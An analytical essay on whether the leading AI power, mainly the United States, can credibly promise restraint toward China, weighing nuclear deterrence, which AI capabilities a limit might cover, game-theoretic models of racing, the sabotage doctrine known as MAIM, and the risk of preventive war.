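# Restraint by the Leading AI Power: Forgoing Decisive Strategic Advantage and Making the Promise Credible

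## Decisive advantage, restraint and credible promises

In AI politics, restraint is a policy in which the leading state gives up some of the power its lead could bring, so that other states have less reason to fear it. The idea grew out of a debate about racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In 2024 several American writers urged the United States to build it before China did. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued in response that the assumptions used to justify a race undermined the case for one, because if the first state to get superintelligence could defeat all the others, they had a reason to attack before it got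 there.

A leader who wants to avoid that attack can promise not to overpower anyone. In most of the literature, the leader is the United States and the rival with the most to fear is China, but the reasoning applies to any two states.

### What counts as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has this advantage when its lead, in technology and other things, is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", according to a passage quoted by Mateusz, a researcher writing for Convergence Analysis. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition from a forthcoming study by Coates, in which the holder can get the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely.

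A state that could dictate terms to the world for two years, until its rivals caught up, would arguably meet Bostrom's definition but would certainly fail the condition about time in Patell and Guest's. It would still frighten its rivals, so a leader can give others reason to arm against it even while truthfully denying that it is anywhere near a decisive advantage in the strict sense.

Sheer strength is not enough either. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where a far stronger United States failed to get the government it wanted, and to North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have violently resisted every attempt at contact. The island is weak evidence because industrial countries have little to gain there, as Mateusz partly concedes. The wars are better evidence, but in each of them the United States was trying to remake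 another country's politics while keeping losses to a level it could accept. A leader who wanted only to disarm a rival, or who cared less about losses, could succeed with a smaller advantage.

Katzke and Futerman use a narrower term, "decisive military advantage", and set two conditions for superintelligence to give a state one. The jump in military power must be very fast, because advantage is relative and a slow increase gives other states time to build their own systems or interfere with the leader's. The new capabilities must also defeat nuclear deterrence. It is disputed whether any AI system could meet both conditions, and Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage is possible.

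### The second strike

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy has tried to destroy them. If a government expects to lose its whole arsenal in a first strike, it has a reason to fire early in a crisis, which gives its enemy a reason to fire even earlier. Weapons that would survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines at sea or on moving trucks, reduce both incentives. Katzke and Futerman trace the present understanding of strategic stability to a joint statement of June 1990, in which the United States and the Soviet Union sought to remove the incentives for a first strike by giving priority to "highly survivable systems". The two arsenals need not be equal. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States might well prevail in an all-out war with China but is not willing to risk a major American city to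 do so. Chinese strategists speak of "asymmetric strategic stability", in which the weaker side is safe as long as each side can still hurt the other.

Deterrence of this kind is hard to overcome because only a few warheads need to get through. If a rival owns 600 warheads and the leader's attack and missile defences together stop 99 per cent of them, six still arrive. On Patell and Guest's account, a leader has a decisive advantage only once it has reduced the expected harm from retaliation below the level of an unacceptable disaster. That level depends partly on technology and partly on how much loss the leader's government would tolerate. A rival cannot observe this tolerance, so it cannot be sure where the threshold lies.

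### Three policies with one name

Restraint in development means not building the systems that would give a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue for such restraint under an international agreement not to pursue superintelligence, with means of checking that each state complies. They do not ask the United States to stop alone. They also hold that the United States can seek a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence, so it would not have to give up AI development altogether.

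A different policy is to keep the lead small. The leader continues to build powerful systems but makes sure its rivals stay close enough that no one can overpower anyone else. Patell and Guest associate this idea with Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 about superintelligence and the balance of power between states.

Patell and Guest study only restraint in use and explicitly set aside the other two policies. They suppose that the United States may someday have AI that would let it easily crush its adversaries, and ask how it could show beforehand that it would not do so. It would promise to forgo what they call "trampling," which means using such an advantage to undermine another country's survival. The promise is narrow, so a leader could grow far richer than any other country and win every trade negotiation for fifty years without breaking it.

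A rival would need to know different things to trust each policy. For restraint in development, Chinese officials would need to know whether certain systems exist. If the United States had promised to keep its lead small, they would need to keep measuring the gap between the two countries. For restraint in use, they would need to predict what an American government will choose to do once nobody can stop it, which is much harder. The policies overlap somewhat. For example, Patell and Guest discuss removing dangerous capabilities from otherwise powerful AI systems, which limits what the leader builds but supports a promise about use.

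### What makes a promise credible

Patell and Guest define a commitment as a pledge to do something in the future or to refrain from it, and they call it credible if adversaries believe the state will keep it. Game theorists require a specific basis for that belief, which is that keeping the pledge will be the rational choice when it falls due.

A baker who sells a shop might promise the buyer not to open another across the street. The baker may well mean it on the day of the sale. But a year later the baker has been paid, the old customers still want the baker's bread, and the shop opposite is empty, so there is good reason to break the promise. A buyer who foresees this will offer less or walk away, even if the baker is honest, because the buyer can't tell an honest baker from one who plans to wait and then open a new shop.

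The buyer could ask other people whether the baker has kept earlier promises and really plans to retire. The buyer and baker could also change the baker's incentives by agreeing a clause that a court would enforce, or by having a solicitor hold part of the price for five years and pay it out only if the baker opens no new shop. Or the baker could sell the ovens and emigrate. Patell and Guest similarly group the ways states can make promises credible. Some give information about what the leader wants, others change its incentives, and the strongest remove the option of breaking the promise.

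No court can enforce the clause between states. Selling a bakery also doesn't make the baker stronger than the judge, whereas a leader must keep its promise of restraint in use just when it may have become stronger than everyone who could punish it for breaking that promise. This shift in power is the root of what theorists of war call a commitment problem.

Patell and Guest think a promise could still prevent war without fully convincing the rival. The rival's alternative to trusting the leader may be preventive war, an attack made now to stop the leader from becoming stronger later, and attacking a nuclear power would be terrible for the rival. If the rival is already unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the leader would abuse it, a modest rise in confidence might be enough to keep it from attacking.

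### The American lead at the end of 2026

The United States leads, by a few months if one compares published models and by a much larger margin if one compares computing capacity.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. In its comparison of the United States and China from 2023 to December 2025, every frontier model was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Its 2026 figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have lagged by an average of four months since January. This is also a rough measure of the gap between the countries, because the strongest open model is Chinese.

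Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the most recent measurement of the gap. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro stood at 337 on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best public American model. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grew only because another 29 days passed.

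Other estimates are higher. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November, puts the American laboratories' lead at six to nine months. Hacking skills bear more directly on military power than most benchmarks do. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The two Chinese models lagged somewhat further behind on long exercises that imitate a whole attack.

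China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Such a percentage is hard to compare with a lag in months. On Raschka's figures, Kimi is about 8 per cent below the leader, which is the same gap as the three-month lag.

All these comparisons depend on models that the public can use, but a government worried about being overpowered has to worry mostly about the models it cannot see. Some Chinese companies keep strong models closed, so counting only open ones may overstate the gap. Raschka acknowledges that American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the gap larger.

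The difference in computing capacity is much larger. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at about nine times. In an Epoch AI study, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to work out how much power its computers could draw, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips they contained. They arrived at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard unit for such comparisons, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Of the Chinese sites they reviewed, only two others are likely to match or slightly exceed it. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times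 as much capacity. Even at the top of the interval, the Chinese site would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will not reach that figure until early 2028.

Chip production supports the same conclusion. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. This comparison between companies overstates the gap between the countries, because Nvidia sells to much of the world.

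Parrack argues that the advantage in chips will matter more as AI improves. A country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and can put more AI workers into its economy or, if necessary, its armed forces. Parrack wants to persuade Americans that they can safely slow down. But the same argument is alarming for Beijing, because it means that China can infer very little from a three-month lag in published models about how fast the United States could extend its lead if it chose to.

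### Companies and governments

Almost none of this capacity belongs to the state. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But a government and its armed forces would presumably be the ones to overpower another country, so a promise of restraint has to address both the companies and the state.

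Patell and Guest give three reasons why the separation between the state and AI companies would do little to reassure a rival. A government can buy AI systems from companies, as it already does with most of its weapons, and the Pentagon has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. The state may also draw closer to the companies as their systems grow more powerful. And even if the state kept its distance, foreign officials might not believe that it had. When AlphaGo, a research project at the private company Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to the power of the American state.

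A White House promise that left the three companies free to build and sell as they liked would therefore do little to calm Chinese planners. A pledge by the companies alone would not limit what the Pentagon might do with systems it had already bought. If China promised something in return, even more parties would be involved. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, many of which surprised outsiders. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

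## Which systems a leader would have to forgo

A state that promises restraint in development has to say what it will not build. "Superintelligence" is too loose a term for this, since a model could outperform every doctor without helping anyone find a Chinese submarine. A better approach is to start with how AI could let one country overpower another, and then ask which systems would make that possible.

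Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists eight routes to such an advantage: a nuclear first strike, drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, the capture of industry, social engineering, cyberweapons, nanotechnology, and methods nobody has thought of yet. Against a nuclear power, all eight face the threat of retaliation. To overcome it, an attacker has to stop the victim's leaders from ordering a second strike, destroy the weapons they would use, or limit the damage to a level the attacker can accept.

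### Disarming a nuclear rival

An attacker could try to prevent nuclear retaliation by destroying the rival's weapons, cutting the networks that carry the order to fire, or shooting down whatever the rival launches. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, think AI would help with all three, but probably not enough to undermine deterrence. They explained their doubts at length in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

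Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, so navies have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes. But a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker would have to find every submarine at once, while the defender jammed its sensors and played recordings of submarine noise into the water. Missile trucks look more vulnerable, because AI is good at the pattern recognition needed to pick them out of satellite images. But even a country with no advanced AI has cheap countermeasures, such as hanging netting over its roads, building dummy trucks and driving the real ones faster.

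Command networks have backups that AI does little to weaken. Some bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically. Winter-Levy cites a cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a missile defence system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

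In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a leader would have no good way to judge the odds of a disarming strike, however confident the AI's forecast, because the strike involves thousands of uncertain steps and nobody can rehearse it. Greater intelligence might not solve this problem. A defender who feared a perfect missile shield could also stop relying on missiles. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, and a state could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities.

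Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming strikes have been too expensive and that AI could change this. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins easily. If AI took over most of the engineering and paperwork, and the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, the side building interceptors would win instead. Similar savings could pay for radar and laser satellites to search the oceans, and for underwater drones to follow what they found.

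Pimpale's forecast does not quite support this, because it has the cost of military hardware falling tenfold by the mid-2030s, while the interceptor in the example becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold fall would only make it as expensive as the missile. Pimpale's evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold fall would have to come from production, and Pimpale points out that a satellite's star tracker can sell for over $100,000 while containing a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. That is a fair point about products made in small numbers, but it applies less well to tens of thousands of interceptors, because a long production run already spreads the cost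 of design over many units.

Pimpale's scenario also requires the leader's costs to fall while the rival's do not. Chinese models are only months behind, so a rival could soon have similar engineering help, though fewer chips to run it on. The scenario therefore needs a large gap that lasts for years.

Experts disagree about how effective a strike would have to be. Many academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would gain the United States nothing. But American policy, as Winter-Levy describes it, has long rested on the view that there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. A Chinese planner who takes that policy seriously will worry about AI even if it falls well short of making a perfect strike possible.

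### Cyberattack, new weapons and influence

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. To be decisive, an attack would have to enter some of the best-guarded networks in the world, stay there unnoticed and work the first time, because testing it on the real target could look like the start of a war. The effect would probably wear off, and Fearon argues that the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before it did. A careful defender can make even a temporary disruption hard to achieve by cutting nuclear systems off from outside networks and keeping codes on paper. Fearon accepts that AI could greatly strengthen one side in a conventional war, at least for a while, if it closed every hole in that side's networks and disabled the other side's.

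It is harder to say what a new weapon would need to do, since nobody knows what AI might design. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers tiny drones that set off small explosions to block missile launchers, and expects them to miss enough launchers to leave perhaps dozens of warheads. Fearon objects more generally that building the factories for a new weapon and teaching an army to use it takes thousands of decisions by people who want different things, which gives a rival time to notice and respond.

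An influence campaign would have to stop the rival's leaders from retaliating, or replace them with people who wouldn't. Fearon admits to having no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. Short of that, such a campaign seems unlikely to succeed. Winter-Levy calls the record of coercing nuclear states through sanctions, information campaigns and cyberattacks "extremely mixed", and considers that a generous description. Fearon expects AI to make subversion easier for individuals and small groups, which is dangerous but doesn't give any one state dominance.

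### Growth in research and industry

Runaway growth would begin when AI did enough AI research to speed up its own improvement. Delaney describes how the first country to automate this research might then widen a small lead by using its AI researchers to build better ones, which would build better ones still. The advantage would become decisive only if these gains compounded faster than rivals could copy or steal them and the leader turned them into working equipment.

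Wealth alone would not give a country a decisive advantage. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and still can't make it do much that it doesn't want to do. But this route matters more than any other for designing a promise, because it would help a country pursue the rest. A country with runaway research would have the cheap engineers that Pimpale's argument requires, and better software for finding submarines and breaking into networks.

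### Sudden or gradual change

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it gain a monopoly on power. In a passage Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they wrote that a country that alone had superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". A companion post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, grants that such a monopoly probably requires defeating mutual assured destruction, "a high bar", but argues that several feasible "superweapons" might do so.

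Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields well before others, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would still have to make things. In biology or strategy, so many causes interact that more intelligence may not bring proportionate gains. The point about factories is strong, but the claim about pace is a forecast from February 2026. Uneven progress can also make things worse, because Beijing would still have reason to fear an American AI that was poor at biology but superb at finding missile trucks.

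Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that the outcome depends on how fast AI turns into military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. Even slow progress can open a window of vulnerability if the defender adapts more slowly. For parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was late to make them quieter, but it was never good enough for a disarming strike. Some windows would also be hard for a rival to detect. It would notice the United States filling the ocean with sensors, but might not notice software that got more out of the data American agencies already collect.

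On this evidence, a decisive advantage over a nuclear power that has time to respond looks unlikely. Coates reaches a similar conclusion on technical grounds, according to Patell and Guest. They cited that study as forthcoming in February 2026, and it still seems to be unpublished, so it can't settle the matter. A fast, partly hidden advance in research would be the exception, and a rival may well plan for it. Delaney estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, but defines disempowerment broadly enough to include a China that survives but is no longer a great power.

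### Where to draw the line

A useful limit would cover only the systems that could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, and rivals would be able to see whether the leader had broken it.

A limit on training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, is the simplest option and the easiest to observe. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, notes that a chip can do only so many calculations per second and that the supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated, so inspectors could in principle account for most of a country's computing power. A fixed limit also addresses what Delaney calls salami-slicing, in which a leader enlarges its training runs so gradually that no single step provokes a response. But training compute is a crude measure of danger. As methods improve, developers can get the same abilities with less compute. The limit would not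 restrict how many copies of a finished model the leader ran, and such copies do the engineering in Pimpale's scenario. It would also block a very large model built for medicine.

A list of forbidden capabilities would let the leader keep far more of its AI systems. The leader might promise not to build AI that can track submarines, break into nuclear command networks or design missile interceptors. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale gives some reason to think that such a list could be fairly complete, because AI will probably lead to weapons that people can already imagine before it leads to any that they can't. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one. But compliance would be hard to observe. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are often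 functionally identical, so an inspector would need access to a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

A limit on how far AI automates AI research would come closest to the source of runaway growth, while leaving most of what companies sell unrestricted. But Delaney calls this line "quite fuzzy and continuous". If AI writes nearly all of a laboratory's code while people choose the experiments, for example, it is unclear whether the laboratory has automated its research. Measuring the code, the decisions or the speed of progress could give three different answers, and private companies would hold the evidence for each. A strict limit would also slow research on making AI safe, which uses many of the same tools.

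Finally, the leader could promise to limit the size of its lead. This fits the rival's fear best, since Delaney argues that the gap between the two countries matters rather than any particular level of capability. But it would let both countries build very powerful systems, so it offers no protection against accidents with them. The two sides would also have to agree on which gap to measure, since the American lead looks small in published models and very large in chips. The leader doesn't fully control the gap either, because the United States could break its promise without building anything new if Chinese laboratories had a bad year.

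A workable promise would probably combine several of these. Training compute could determine which projects to examine more closely, and a short list of capabilities could then define what the leader may build. Separate limits could apply to the satellites, interceptors and underwater drones that a disarming strike would require. Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap some of this equipment, though a leader would need a reason to sign it. The largest gap would be software that makes better use of existing sensors.

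### A research model with no weapons training

Suppose an American laboratory trains a general research model on physics, engineering and ocean science, and leaves out everything about weapons. Marine biologists use it to find a better way to pick out faint, regular whale calls from loud shipping noise, and the same method can pick out the sound of a submarine's machinery.

In a document on international security, OpenAI asks readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one first went to sea, undersea sensing would be fifty years ahead of where it was once expected to be when that submarine retired.

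A compute limit would cover the whale model only if the laboratory had used a very large amount of compute to train it. A limit on automated AI research wouldn't apply, because nobody is using the model for that. A limit on the lead would matter only if Chinese laboratories had nothing comparable. Better sensors might even help China guard the waters its submarines use, which are generally close to home.

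The effect of a list of forbidden capabilities depends heavily on its wording. If the list forbids training a model to track submarines, the laboratory can comply and the navy can still get a tracking method. If it forbids any model that could help track them, the laboratory must give up much of ocean science and probably a good part of signal processing too. Training the model to refuse military questions would achieve little, since a naval engineer could ask how to track whales instead.

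The leader could instead forgo the hardware. To follow submarines continuously, its navy would need large numbers of underwater drones, and a rival would have some chance of seeing those being built. But the navy could still run the new method on the sensors it already has. To rule this out, the leader would have to promise that its armed forces would not use the results, which is restraint in use rather than in development.

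## Whether holding back serves the leader

A leader that forgoes such systems would give up a good deal, so it would want something in return. A rival who feels safer is less likely to attack the leader's laboratories, or to abandon caution in order to catch up. Holding back may also help the leader at home, since a system that could overpower other countries could also overpower the leader's own courts and legislature. The main worry about holding back is that the rival would use the pause to take the lead.

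### The Manhattan Trap

The argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman grant these assumptions without defending them, and ask what a rival who shared these beliefs would do.

Such a rival could try to stop an American project without starting an all-out war. It could use cyberattacks or conventional strikes against data centres and chip factories, and hope that the United States would rather lose the project than begin a nuclear exchange.

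Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without running this risk. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might keep its project secret, but the buildings and power supply would be hard to hide, and even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety. Spying poses a similar dilemma. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the United States is funding its rival's progress, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

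China currently seems to believe it can keep up. Its published models are only months behind, and Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and did not think China would soon be at a serious disadvantage. As long as China believes this, it has little reason to bomb anything, but an American breakthrough could change its mind quickly.

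An American project that escaped attack could still go wrong. A decisive advantage requires very fast AI improvement, which leaves the builders less time to learn to control the AI. Even if they did control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) gives a short version of the argument and warns that the traditional limits on executive power would become "merely advisory".

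The best-known case for racing also gives a reason to worry about this last danger. *Situational Awareness*, published in 2024 by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues for beating China partly because a dictator with superintelligence could command robotic soldiers and police who never disobey, and so would never need to fear a coup or a revolt. The same reasoning applies to an American president with those robots.

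### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that the United States must race because China will race regardless. This argument treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer neither racing to both racing. The leader's payoff comes first in the illustrative table below.

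| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **Leader races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the leader gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If the rival races, the leader gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the leader in both cases, so it races. The rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 1.

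Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. The next table uses their numbers but lists the two payoffs in the opposite order.

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Leader races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only difference is the payoff for racing alone, which has fallen from 12 to 2. A country that wins the race may suffer an attack, lose control of its system or lose its democracy, so Katzke and Futerman consider victory worth much less than mutual restraint. Neither side then wants to race unless it expects the other to. Mutual racing is still a stable outcome, but mutual restraint is now stable too.

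If the leader thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is therefore better when *q* is above one in nine, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still support a deal.

That low figure depends on a payoff of only 0 for a country that holds back alone, which is barely worse than the 1 it gets when both race. Yet Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments treat being at an enemy's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If the 0 becomes −20, the game is still a trust dilemma, but the leader needs to be about 72 per cent sure that its rival will also hold back, which would require much better inspections.

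Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when one game becomes the other. In their model, two equal countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them gets there first. The winner receives *A* and the loser *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost *c* on both, through accidents, misuse or war. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

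(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game, with the same two stable outcomes as the trust dilemma, when the left side is smaller than *c*. Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and a country that goes slowly alone wins a quarter of the time. Accelerating alone then gains 0.25 × 80, or 20. If the shared cost is 10, both countries accelerate. If it is 30, each would go slowly as long as the other did.

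In this model, raising *c* never makes it worthwhile for a country to go slowly alone. Once its rival accelerates, both countries incur *c* anyway, so going slowly only lowers the country's chance of winning. This follows from the assumption that one country racing is as dangerous as two, which Abraham and colleagues say later work could change. They also treat the countries as equals, but a leader with a comfortable margin could slow down somewhat and still be more likely to win than its rival.

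They extend the model to many rounds, and the technology might arrive in any of them. Cooperation is easier if arrival looks distant, because the ordinary returns from careful development then matter more. It is also easier if each side can detect cheating and respond by accelerating. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a bleaker result. Root's one-round game ends in mutual sabotage, and adding repeated play, "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

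### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The threat of sabotage could also help keep the peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any bid for a monopoly. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A threatened state could begin by covertly spoiling training runs and escalate as far as physically attacking data centres. If the threat is believable, a leader gains little by racing, because others will sabotage its work. In the tables, this lowers the payoff for racing while the other side holds back, so it could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

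Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think the threat is real because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They would treat fully autonomous AI research as the clearest provocation.

Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that either country could carry out the threat. Without nuclear weapons, neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory. Spies are unlikely to learn enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious moment to start one. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack. Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. The two sides in the Cold War avoided direct war because neither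 could gain by striking first, whereas this doctrine would keep both sides constantly ready to strike first.

Several of these objections first appeared in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and Hendrycks and Khoja replied to that version. They say that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts their doctrine, and that agreed steps of escalation, talks about what would provoke sabotage, and inspections would at least make the danger more orderly. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid.

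The comparison with the power grid is not very reassuring. Everyone would notice a national blackout, but a laboratory where AI has taken over the research looks much like any other from outside. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. They argue more convincingly that rejecting the doctrine wouldn't remove anyone's motive for sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence and looks for changes that could make it work.

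If Mazarr is right, the leader has less to fear from sabotage, and so has one less reason to hold back. But Mazarr also expects progress to be too gradual and uneven to give anyone a monopoly, which would leave the leader less to gain by racing.

### The chance of a preventive war

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players don't suffer the losses of a real war, so the game probably overstates how ready governments would be to fight.

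Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios in which fear of a rival's AI might lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war is low, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop another state from getting one.

This considerably weakens the first part of the Manhattan Trap. An American president who expects China to protest, spy and perhaps sabotage, but not to attack, has less reason to stop. The finding is much less comforting for China, because it suggests that the country most likely to start the war is the one that already has the AI and wants to keep it to itself. Either a promise not to build the system or a believable promise not to use it to start such a war would remove that danger.

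Even a low chance of war between nuclear powers is serious. A 1 per cent chance of a war that would kill 100 million people, for example, is an expected loss of a million lives.

### The case against holding back

Aschenbrenner's case for racing starts from the Gulf War of 1991. American-led forces, with technology 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops, while tens of thousands of Iraqis died. He argues that superintelligence might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but he expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear weapons too.

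Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty to freeze AI would be unstable, because even a few months of secret work might be decisive. The arms agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so secretly building another hundred would have gained either side very little. In a world with no warheads, a hundred would let the cheat dominate everyone, and he thinks an AI freeze would resemble that world.

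Racing is also supposed to make AI safer, because a country with a two-year lead could use six months of it to learn to control its systems, a pause that would be too long for a country only two months ahead. Once American victory was certain, the United States would offer China a promise not to interfere in its affairs and a share of AI's peaceful benefits, in exchange for limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

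The American lead in published models is now much closer to two months than to two years. By Aschenbrenner's reckoning, that leaves almost no margin for safety, so the United States would first have to widen its lead, and that would alarm Beijing most. The offer to China is itself a promise to use the advantage with restraint, and it would come after China's last chance to resist. Aschenbrenner concedes that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", at least initially.

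In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the more practical objection that China would cheat. American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't comply. They say Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union broke arms agreements, and the other parties did little about it. China is also behind in models and chips, so it gains from any rule that slows everyone down while it tries to speed up. Inspectors would have nothing to count, since the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go as fast as it can and deny China chips, software and talent.

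Their point about unequal compliance is strong. If they are right, a leader that signs a mutual agreement ends up holding back alone, which is the worst outcome in both tables. But some of their evidence counts against their plan. They describe a case in which Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking such chips through cloud services. Those are failures of export control, the policy they want to rely on. If the United States learned to track its chips well enough to make that policy work, it could use the same tracking to help check compliance with a treaty, though not to count the chips that China makes itself.

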